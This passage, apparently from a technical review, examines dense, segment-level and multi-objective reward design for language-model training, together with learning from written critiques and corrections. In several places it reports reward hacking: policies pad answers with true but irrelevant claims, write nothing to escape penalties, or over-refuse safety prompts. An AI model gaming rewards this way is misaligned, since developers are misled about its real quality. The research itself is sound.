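They may be right, but the two figures are for different tasks. The completeness labels came from a matching rule, which is probably more consistent than people choosing between answers with different flaws. Some of the preference model's apparent mistakes are probably cases where annotators would disagree. A fairer test would add each answer's three scores and check how often people preferred the answer with the higher total. Wu and colleagues don't report this test, so their figures don't show that span labels produce a better judge of whole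 answers.

The relevance model classified about 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model about 77.8% of sentences. Always predicting "no error" would score about 52% and 68%, the shares of error-free sub-sentences and sentences in the training data. Both classifiers matched the workers' labels less often than two workers matched each other, which suggests that better classifiers were possible. The researchers examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all concerned background information that a reader could reasonably call either useful or irrelevant. The factuality model often went wrong on sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them.

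These mistakes also change the effective weights. If the relevance model's errors are random, an irrelevant sub-sentence gets −1 in 69.6% of cases and +1 in the rest, for an average of −0.39, so its weight of 0.3 acts like 0.12. By the same calculation, the factuality weight of 0.5 acts like 0.28. Factuality therefore counts for about 2.4 times as much as relevance, instead of the 1.7 times the developers chose. Replacing one reward model with a better one would change this ratio again, even if the set weights stayed the same.

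### Padding in later factuality rewards

Later projects kept the idea of separate rewards but changed where the scores come from. *FoRAG*, for example, applied segment rewards to factuality in long answers based on web searches, and treats ordinary RLHF as the special case in which the whole answer is one segment. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence. Their reward for an answer with T claims, of which F have support, is:

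reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the share of claims that have support, and the second rewards detail. For the third, a language model judges relevance and general quality. Chen and colleagues added it because they had seen the kind of padding that the arithmetic for answer A predicts. When they asked an early policy who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

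They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the three terms. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
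| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the highest precision had the lowest win rate because it filled its answers with true but irrelevant general statements. A developer who looked only at factuality would have chosen it. The table also shows that a term's weight is a poor guide to its effect. For an answer with 38 supported claims, the detail term, with a weight of 0.01, adds about 0.04 to the reward, compared with roughly 0.75 from precision, but adding the detail term cut the win rate by 6.6 percentage points.

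The relevance term may not be enough to prevent padding. If 7 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, the precision term is 7/11, or 0.64. Adding five true claims about something else raises it to 12/16, or 0.75. This gain of 0.11 is more than the 0.1 that the relevance term can subtract. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when they reproduced the method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, and 36% of the policy's biographies contained such claims.

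The reward clearly allows padding, but their reproduction doesn't establish that it increased padding. They trained for only a tenth as long as Chen and colleagues, and every model they tested that wrote long answers included many irrelevant claims. When they stopped counting those claims, the trained policy's precision on biographies fell by 4 points and the untrained model's by 7. On more general questions, the drops were 15 and 13 points, respectively.

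### When one reward is easier to earn

Changing the weights works poorly when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematical problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, during which their accuracy fell. With a standard training algorithm, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

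Part of the trouble comes from the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, adds up the rewards for each answer, then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two answers, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, so an answer that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets a single goal. Liu and colleagues rescale each reward separately before adding them, which gives the answer with both rewards 1.41. On AIME, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with separate rescaling.

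A larger improvement came when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, which raised accuracy with separate rescaling to 57.7%. However, the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, though it was still well below the 85.6% measured before training. Each reduction in the weight on length now produced more overlong answers, as expected.

A developer could make a similar change to Wu's formula by adding the 0.5 for a true sentence only if the sentence is also relevant. The sentence about 1953 would then contribute −0.3, answer A would score 0.36, and deleting the sentence would raise the total to 0.66. This seems better to me than adjusting the weights, because it removes the reward for padding whatever the weights are. However, it makes the relevance model's mistakes more harmful. If the model wrongly marks a true and useful sentence as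 irrelevant, the sentence's contribution drops from +0.8 to +0.2 under the current formula, and would drop to −0.3 under the new rule.

A related weakness of sums is that they don't distinguish an answer that is mediocre throughout from one with a single serious flaw, as *Quark Medical Alignment* notes in a summary of earlier criticism. With equal weights, a medical answer that scores 3 each for safety, accuracy and clarity ties with one that scores 1 for safety, 3 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by marking some criteria as essential and giving no reward to an answer that fails any of them, however well it does on the rest.

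They tested their method on questions about images, using three training datasets. Average scores across 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for the final answer alone. The method includes several other changes, so this comparison doesn't show how much the essential criteria contributed. Such a strict rule could also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If factuality were essential, answer A would get 0 for its false temperature, the same as an entirely wrong answer. If every sampled answer to a prompt contained an error, they would all get 0, and GRPO wouldn't favor any of them.

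### Changing the weights during training

Fixed weights can also prevent the combined score from favoring some compromises. Suppose a terse version of a policy scores 1 for conciseness and 0 for completeness, an exhaustive version scores 0 and 1, and a balanced version scores 0.4 on both. Many users would choose the balanced version, but no fixed weights that add up to 1 rank it first, because it always totals 0.4 while either the terse or the exhaustive version totals at least 0.5.

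*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to address this problem. One keeps the developer's weights but increases the whole reward when the policy reaches a compromise between the rewards that no earlier version matched. The other changes the weights. At each training step, it calculates how the policy's parameters would have to change to improve each reward. It then raises a reward's weight if the policy still has much to learn from that reward and if learning it would also improve the others.

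Lu and colleagues tested the second method on mathematical problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness dropped from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. With GRPO, the policies matched the best accuracy from fixed weights (83.6%) and used an average of 650 tokens instead of 831. With another algorithm, accuracy was slightly lower than with fixed weights (82% compared with 83%), but the policies used 701 tokens instead of 824.

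*SAW* (2026) weights each reward by a simpler signal, how much the reward varies across a batch of answers relative to its average. If nearly all answers already earn a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so that reward gets less weight. The paper reports consistent improvements on two kinds of task.

These methods direct training towards whatever the policy can still learn, which may not be what users care about most. They also don't account for errors in the rewards. In the experiments by Liu and Lu, simple rules could check most of the goals, such as a correct final answer or a length limit. Wu's classifiers misjudged between a fifth and a third of the segments. Random mistakes also make a reward vary, so a method that gives more weight to rewards that vary could favor the least reliable reward model.

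Better weights also cannot remove a real conflict between goals, which *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls an ongoing challenge for methods that add up rewards. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, accuracy consistently fell as answers got shorter, and changing the weights during training helped little. They suspect that the models lacked the capacity to improve at both. Developers then have to decide which goal matters more, or set a minimum score for one and improve the other as far as that allows.

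## Scoring sentences and steps with few or no human span labels

Wu and colleagues got their dense rewards from people who marked errors span by span. Such labels can give the reward model new information, for example that the temperature in answer A is false. They can also improve credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an answer earned or lost the reward. Wu's toxicity experiment, where the two policies differed only in when they received the reward, showed that better credit assignment can help without any new information. A developer who only wants better credit assignment may not need people to mark spans, because a program can divide a reward learned from cheaper labels among the parts of an answer.

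### Sentence rewards from ordinary comparisons

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, trained a reward model to score sentences using only pairwise preferences. A separate program first splits each answer into sentences. The reward model then outputs a running score at the end of each sentence, which covers everything up to that point. The reward for a sentence is the change in the running score:

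reward for sentence i = r(prompt and sentences 1 to i) − r(prompt and sentences 1 to i − 1)

The score for the whole answer is a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights that add up to 1. An attention mechanism sets the weights by comparing a summary of the whole answer with a summary of the text up to the end of each sentence, and gives more weight to the sentences where the two match best. The whole-answer score goes into the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so training on comparisons adjusts the sentence rewards and the weights together.

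Suppose the running score for answer A starts at 0 and moves to 1.0, −0.5 and −0.8 after its three sentences. The sentence rewards are the changes, +1.0, −1.5 and −0.3. With equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel, leaving only the final score minus the starting score. Both answers in a pair have the same starting score, so this would be an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is −0.64 and depends on the score after each sentence. The model still has to learn from many pairs which sentence is at fault.

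This model scored 80.7% on RewardBench, 2.7 percentage points more than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. About two thirds of the gain came from the reasoning questions, where this model led by 7.1 points.

Qiu and colleagues also trained policies in a way that helps separate the effect of better scores from the effect of better credit assignment. An ordinary reward model can also provide sentence rewards, calculated as the change in its score after each sentence, and the sentence-level model can provide a single score at the end. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's, after an adjustment for length.

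| Reward model | When the policy receives the reward | Policy with 3 billion parameters | Policy with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Once, at the end | 56.0% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary | After each sentence | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Sentence-level | Once, at the end | 60.3% | 63.4% |
| Sentence-level | After each sentence | 60.3% | 71.5% |

For the larger policy, rewarding each sentence added 5.3 points with the ordinary model and 8.1 with the sentence-level model. For the smaller policy, it added 1.9 points with the ordinary model and nothing with the sentence-level model. The sentence-level model beat the ordinary one in all four comparisons, so its scores seem to have improved as well. But these results come from a single random seed, and the length adjustment matters. Without it, the smaller policy did worse with sentence rewards from the ordinary model than with one score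 at the end (54.9% compared with 71.6%), and its answers were less than half as long.

Rewarding tokens instead of sentences did not work better. With a model that rewards every token, the smaller policy's answers became almost four times as long as with sentence rewards. That model adds up its token rewards, which encourages padding, as in Wu's formula. In the sentence-level model, a filler sentence instead takes weight away from the other sentences. Qiu and colleagues did not compare their sentence rewards with human span labels, so the results show that the rewards are useful for training but not that they identify the right sentences.

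### Token rewards from rewritten answers

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) also start from pairwise preferences, but their reward model outputs text. Given a prompt and the rejected answer, it learns to write the chosen answer. Given the chosen answer, it learns to copy it. A program then compares the policy's answer with the reward model's output:

1. The reward model rewrites the policy's answer. Every token before the first difference earns +1.
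2. From that point on, the reward model reads the policy's own text up to each token and predicts the next one. The policy's token earns −1 if it differs from the prediction and 0 if it matches.

If the reward model's only edit to answer A would be to change "105" to "70", each token before "105" gets +1, "105" gets −1, and each token after it gets 0.

This rule makes the total depend heavily on where the first difference falls. In an answer of 50 tokens, a single change at token 5 gives a total of 3, while the same change at token 45 gives 43. Annotators also usually compare two separately written answers, rather than an answer and its correction, and the two differ in many ways that had no effect on the annotator's choice. The reward model may therefore penalize harmless wording as much as a false number.

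The method nevertheless did well in tests on two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, which summarized dialogues, summarized Reddit posts and responded to prompts about unsafe topics. On average, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on token rewards to one trained with PPO on an ordinary reward model in 76.9% of comparisons. When the researchers instead gave the policy the sum of the token rewards at the end of each response, the average against the same baseline was still 73.5%. Most of the advantage therefore came from the new reward model, and only a few points came from better credit assignment.

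Credit assignment mattered more on the safety prompts. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model learned to refuse instead of giving safe and useful answers. On a separate measure of helpfulness, the larger policy scored −2.7 before training and −12.2 after training with that reward model. It scored −8.2 with the summed reward and −4.0 with token rewards, which also produced the safest answers.

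The positive rewards were essential. When Zhou and colleagues removed them and kept only the penalties, a policy could avoid every penalty by writing nothing. The smaller policy did so 68.5% of the time and the larger one 86% of the time.

### Token rewards from written critiques

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets its dense labels from GPT-4o instead of people. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and then quotes the good and poor spans its critique supports. The researchers train a smaller reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to produce the same kind of critique and list of spans. During reinforcement learning, the reward model critiques each of the policy's answers, and a program finds the quoted spans in the text. Tokens in good spans get a reward of +1, tokens in poor spans get −1, and all others get 0. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards and the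 usual drift penalty.

For answer A, the reward model might quote the sentence about air pressure as good, and quote "105 °C" and the sentence about 1953 as poor. The policy receives only the numbers, not the critique.

The table compares the method with PPO using one score per answer. The "no reasoning" column shows results when GPT-4o listed the spans without first reasoning or writing a critique.

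| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO, one score | Text2Grad, no reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: overlap with human-written ones (ROUGE-L) | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming problems solved at the first attempt | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions: win rate on AlpacaEval | 22.6% | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

The full method did best on all three tasks, but the version without reasoning did worse than ordinary PPO on two of them. Dense rewards therefore don't make up for poor labels. In another baseline, GPT-4o marked each clause of a summary or block of code as correct or incorrect, and PPO with these step rewards also did slightly worse than PPO with one score per answer.

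Unlike the previous two studies, this one doesn't separate the effect of information from the effect of credit assignment. The ordinary reward model learned from preferences or unit tests, while the Text2Grad model learned from GPT-4o's critiques, so the two were trained on different information. Wang and colleagues don't report a version that adds up the token rewards and gives the total at the end.

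They tested whether denser labels help. GPT-4o normally marked about 30% of the tokens in a summary. When it had to judge tokens individually, it marked about 70%, including many function words such as "the" and "of", and ROUGE-L dropped to 0.196, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Human feedback, converted to token rewards in the same way as GPT-4o's spans, gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, close to the 0.291 from GPT-4o.

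GPT-4o's labels cost less than half a cent per answer, while Wu's workers received $1.65. But the smaller reward model reproduces GPT-4o's labels only roughly. On general questions, it found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and 46% of the tokens it marked as poor matched GPT-4o's. Human reviewers still judged 82% of its annotations on these questions to be correct. People seem to accept many marks that another annotator would not have made, as the translators did when they reviewed each other's marks.

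### Step labels in mathematics

Researchers have studied span labels most thoroughly in mathematics, where a solution divides naturally into steps and a program can check the final answer. Process supervision means labeling the steps, and outcome supervision means labeling the final result.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a language model. Annotators marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Its score for a solution is the product of these probabilities, so ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct score about 0.60.

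For each problem, the reward model chose among many sampled solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, the solution chosen by the model trained on step labels had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. Because the two models had different training data, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training smaller models on identical solutions with the large step-trained model as the annotator. At every amount of data, step labels worked best, followed by labels for whole solutions. Checking only the final answer worked worst, because it gives full credit to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

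This experiment isolates the benefit of the extra information in step labels. Both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, but only step labels show where the first one is. In a wrong solution with ten steps, that location provides at most 3.3 more bits of information. Better credit assignment in the policy's training can't explain the result, because Lightman and colleagues never trained the policy against these reward models.

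Human step labels are expensive, so later work tried to derive them from final answers. In the usual method, a language model continues a partial solution several times and a program checks how many continuations reach the right answer (*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, 2025). If 6 of 8 succeed from the end of step 3 but only 1 of 8 from the end of step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses the share of successes directly as the training target. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search, which needs about 4 checks instead of 16 to find the first mistake in a 16-step solution. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the continuations. It uses final answers to train a model that predicts whether a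 partial solution will succeed, then looks for the step where the predicted chance of success drops.

These methods replace human work with computation, but the labels are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a new mistake after a correct one. *SCAN* (2025) identifies this noise and the amount of computation required as the two main problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions. Human labels gave the best results with the least data, labels from a language model acting as judge came second, and labels from sampled continuations came last despite having the largest dataset.

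Other developers dropped step labels and trained policies directly on whether the final answer was right, as with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. This approach is attractive partly because a fixed check is harder to game than a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step verifiers bring back the weaknesses that checking final answers had removed, and proposes checking each step with a program instead. Neither kind of check is available for most open-ended questions, including the one about boiling water.

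### The theoretical objection

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that learning from whole-answer labels is not fundamentally much harder than learning from step labels. They consider tasks with H steps, where each step earns a reward but the learner observes only the total. The learner finds step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then uses them as if someone had labelled the steps. The error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to:

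H^1.5 × √(C × log(M / δ) / n)

Here n is the number of labelled answers, M is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and C measures how well the data cover what the policy does. Standard methods that learn from step labels also need data in proportion to C, so learning without those labels multiplies the data needed by at most a power of H. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many labelled answers, whereas earlier analyses allowed for exponential growth.

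Errors that cancel out in one solution's total can show up in the total of another solution that shares a part with it. Suppose a model overrates the opening of a solution by 1 and underrates its ending by 1, so the total is still right. If the data also contain that ending after a different opening, which the model rates correctly, the total for that second solution will be too low by 1. With enough such combinations, the only errors left are ones that hardly affect the totals.

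This argument works only if different paths pass through the same situations, and C measures whether the data contain enough of those situations. C is the largest ratio, across all steps in all situations, between how often the new policy takes a step and how often the policy that produced the data does. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, and the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2. For a language model, however, the situation is all the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, so the ratios multiply and C is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is a step, covering the steps amounts to covering whole answers. If the new policy writes something that could never occur in the data, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

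A large C also weakens the guarantees for step labels, so it doesn't prove that step labels are better. It means the theorem guarantees little about a policy that has moved far from its training data, which is when reward hacking is most likely.

The result extends to pairwise preferences, but the bound is multiplied by e^(2V), where V is the range of possible total rewards. When V is 3, that factor is about 400. When one answer is far better than the other, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

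The paper also advises developers who label steps automatically to reward the change in the chance of success rather than the chance itself. Suppose a useful step raises the chance from 50% to 80% and two empty steps leave it there. Rewarding the chance gives all three steps 0.8, but rewarding the change gives the useful step 0.3 and the empty steps nothing. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change leads to the best policy, while rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. Qiu's sentence rewards are also changes in a running score.

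In a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study policies that gather new data as they learn. With good coverage, whole-answer rewards are again almost as useful as step rewards. But they also construct a two-step task, with a reward that depends on d features, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² using step rewards but exponentially using only whole-answer rewards. Step rewards can therefore help greatly when they expose a simple pattern that whole-answer rewards obscure. The task is artificial, and neither paper includes experiments with language models, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

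Both papers also assume that the whole-answer label is the sum of the step rewards plus random noise. This makes them useful for thinking about credit assignment, but human labels often break the assumption. A solution with two wrong steps passes a check of its final answer if the mistakes cancel out. An annotator may also choose answer B without noticing the false temperature in A. If most annotators miss such errors, no method of dividing up their preferences can recover the errors, whereas someone asked to check each sentence might look up the temperature.

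## Turning comments and corrections into training examples

Before training on a written comment, developers have to convert it into examples or numbers. They usually have a language model revise the answer to address the comment. They can then train the policy to imitate this refinement, or treat the refinement and the original as a preference pair. They can also train separate models to write comments and make edits.

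### Correcting answer A by hand

The comment on answer A in the first section was that the Everest temperature is wrong and the climbing date is off the subject. Acting on one complaint at a time gives three versions:

- A₀ is the original answer.
- A₁ replaces "105 °C" with "about 70 °C".
- A₂ also drops the sentence about 1953. It reads: "Air pressure is lower at high altitude, so water's vapour pressure matches it at a lower temperature. On the summit of Everest, water boils at about 70 °C."

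| Method | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The question, with A₂ as the answer |
| First edit only | A₁ preferred to A₀ |
| Full rewrite | A₂ preferred to A₀ |
| Stepwise edits | A₁ preferred to A₀, A₂ preferred to A₁ |

If the annotator also chose answer B over the original, that adds the pair "B preferred to A₀". None of these examples compares A₂ with B. Most people would presumably choose A₂, since it is now correct and explains the cause, but the developer would have to ask annotators to be sure.

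### Imitating the refinement

The best-known early method is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues introduced in a short paper in 2022. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed it further. After a person has commented on one of the policy's answers, ILF has three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several refinements (five in the main experiment).
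2. A language model picks the refinement that best acts on the comment.
3. The developers fine-tune the policy to produce that refinement from the prompt alone.

They can then collect comments on the new policy's answers and repeat the process.

In 2022 the researchers wrote the comments themselves and chose the refinement most similar to the comment. This method did no better than random choice on hired annotators' comments, which were more varied. The later version asks a language model whether each refinement is an improvement, and its choice beat a random one 56% of the time. The longest refinement beat a random one 65% of the time, probably because 77% of the comments were about missing content.

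Scheurer and colleagues also interpret ILF as Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution and reweights it in light of evidence. Ordinary RLHF has the same form. The policy that maximizes the average score minus the drift penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting model's probability × e^(score / τ)

ILF aims at a distribution in which each refinement has a probability proportional to:

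probability of writing it given the prompt, first answer and comment × e^(R / T)

The first factor is an average over possible first answers and comments. R measures how well the refinement acts on the comment, and T sets how strongly R counts. Training alternates between sampling from this distribution and fitting the policy to the samples, to raise the probability that the policy's answers are good. In practice the researchers set T close to zero, so only the refinement with the highest R remains. The argument assumes that comments are informative and that refinements improve on the first answers, so it gives a reason to expect ILF to work only when both are true.

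The main experiment used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts. Each method in the table used 5,000 training examples, and the percentages show how often people preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

| What the method learned from | Preferred to human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Comments (ILF) | 36.0% |
| Human-written summaries | 35.4% |
| Comparisons | 45.1% |
| Comments and comparisons | 50.8% |

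Comments and comparisons together worked better than either alone, but comparisons contributed more. Part of the advantage of comparisons came from extra computation, because both methods that used them generated 64 summaries and picked the best with a reward model. The combined method also required more annotation. A comparison took about 62 seconds and a comment 183, almost as long as writing an ideal summary, which took 196. An annotator could have made about four comparisons in the time needed for one comment and one comparison. More comparisons would probably have helped too, since the reward model's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 73.4% when the number of comparisons went from 1,000 to 5,000.

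These results are now mainly of historical interest. In a preliminary test where models had to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and a 6.7-billion-parameter version only 8.2%. Two years later, CH-Wang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite long answers in response to several complaints.

Researchers have also changed what the policy learns from the comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts ILF, which leaves the comment out of the fine-tuning examples, with later methods that keep it in so that the model learns which correction a comment calls for, though it may also learn to follow mistaken comments. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the policy to predict the comment. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*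 (2026) applies reinforcement learning to drafts and refinements together, so that the policy performs better in use without needing comments. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the policy uses a critique to rewrite its answer from its last error onwards. A teacher model that can see the critique evaluates each token of the new text, and the policy learns to produce that text without seeing the critique.

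### Refinements as preference pairs

Imitation uses only the refinement, so the policy never learns from the contrast with the original. Developers can use that contrast to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, or train the policy on it directly. The most common direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats the change in the policy's own probabilities as a score:

r(answer) = τ × log [P(answer) / P₀(answer)]

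P and P₀ are again the probabilities under the policy and the starting model. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss, so it needs no separate reward model.

CH-Wang and colleagues used methods of this kind to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on spans that annotators had liked or disliked in its answers. Given all of one annotator's feedback on an answer, the model first rewrote the answer by fixing one disliked span at a time, from left to right. A program rejected any sequence of rewrites in which one step changed several places. This left 1,303 single-span edits to 277 answers, which the researchers turned into pairs using the methods shown in the table for answer A.

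They compared the resulting policies by Elo rating, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Four people made the human judgements, and an evaluator based on GPT-4 made the automated ones.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the full rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons (A/B pairs) | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
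| First edits | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

In human ratings, the policy trained on all stepwise edits leads the one trained on A/B pairs by 169 points, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. But these ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, or 12 to 13 for each pair of policies. The 95% interval for the lead is 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. The intervals for the leads over first edits and full rewrites both include zero. In the automated judge's ratings, based on 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts, stepwise edits are clearly ahead of A/B pairs and first edits, but not clearly ahead of full rewrites.

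The sample of 277 stepwise edits did almost as well as the full set, so most of the gain does not come from having more pairs. The 277 first edits, which also change one span each, did much worse with the automated judge. The variety of edits seems to matter more than their number, since the first edits always fix the earliest complaint and leave the later ones in place, while the sample includes edits from anywhere in an answer.

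The policies also started from different models. The one trained on A/B pairs started from the original model, while the others started from a model already trained to imitate the full rewrites. Imitation alone did not raise the Elo rating, so it can't explain the gain by itself. It may still have made the later training more effective, for example by making text like the rewrites more probable. Training on the A/B pairs from the imitation model would have shown whether it did.

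A more important gap is that CH-Wang and colleagues didn't have the model rewrite its answers without human feedback. Language models can often improve an answer without being told what is wrong with it. When Scheurer and colleagues tested this, people preferred the refinement to the original 59.4% of the time without a comment and 63.9% with one, so about two thirds of the improvement over an even split came from rewriting alone. The comments did make the changes more relevant, since refinements fixed the most important problem 49.6% of the time with a comment and 30.8% without. CH-Wang and colleagues compared human feedback plus rewriting with human choices alone, so their experiment can't separate the value of the span labels from that of the rewriting.

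### Why training can fail on nearly identical answers

Pairing an answer with its corrected version gives a precise training example, but DPO can fail when the two differ by only a few words. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, so the loss can decrease even as both answers become less likely.

Suppose the policy is about to state the temperature in answer A. It gives the correct "70" a probability of 20% and the false "105" a probability of 40%. Training then lowers these to 10% and 2%. The correct number is now half as likely as before, but the false one is only a twentieth as likely, so the correct number has become more likely relative to the false one. With τ at 0.1, the loss for this choice falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The remaining 88% of the probability is now on other continuations, which may be just as false.

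In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and reproduce it with one-word answers. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% and "Yes" became much more likely. A language model represents each word as a vector, and a word is more probable the better its vector matches the model's internal state. Training moves that state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can match "Yes" better than "No".

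For longer answers, the researchers add up the model's internal states over each answer and measure how similar the two sums are. The more similar they are, the more the preferred answer tends to lose probability. In one experiment, training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that raises the preferred answer's probability. But a developer who trains on corrections can't easily do this, since it could remove most of the data.

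The second edit to answer A has a different problem. A₁ and A₂ are identical up to the end of the sentence about Everest, so the effects of that shared text cancel out. DPO then only compares stopping there with continuing to the sentence about 1953. It lowers the probability of that whole sentence, including the probability of "1953" after "Climbers first reached that summit in". The policy could therefore become less sure of a correct date because an annotator found it irrelevant.

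Several newer methods try to focus the penalty on the words at fault. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected answer if penalizing them would also make preferred answers less likely. Across 11 benchmarks, its average score was 0.97 points higher than DPO's. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works with structured records in which one wrong label may be the only difference between two answers. It adds a term that raises the probability of correct tokens when the policy is unsure of them. *TD-DPO* (2026) weights the tokens that two answers share separately from those that differ. This seems well suited to corrections, because a program can find the changed words by comparing the two versions.

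*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two losses that specify whether each answer should become more or less likely. APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected answer more. This is useful because a preference pair doesn't show how good either answer is. If the preferred answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the policy usually writes answers worth 9, making the preferred answer more likely could make the policy worse.

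They tested these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts and GPT-4-turbo's slight revisions of those answers, made without any human comments. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, the best version of the policy from each training run gained 7.65 points with APO-zero and 0.55 with DPO. On a later set of questions, the gap was much smaller, with gains of 5.95 for APO-zero and 5.05 for DPO. When GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers instead of revising the old ones, APO-zero made the policy worse on both sets. So the small, relevant differences between the answers seem to have mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote the preferred answers.

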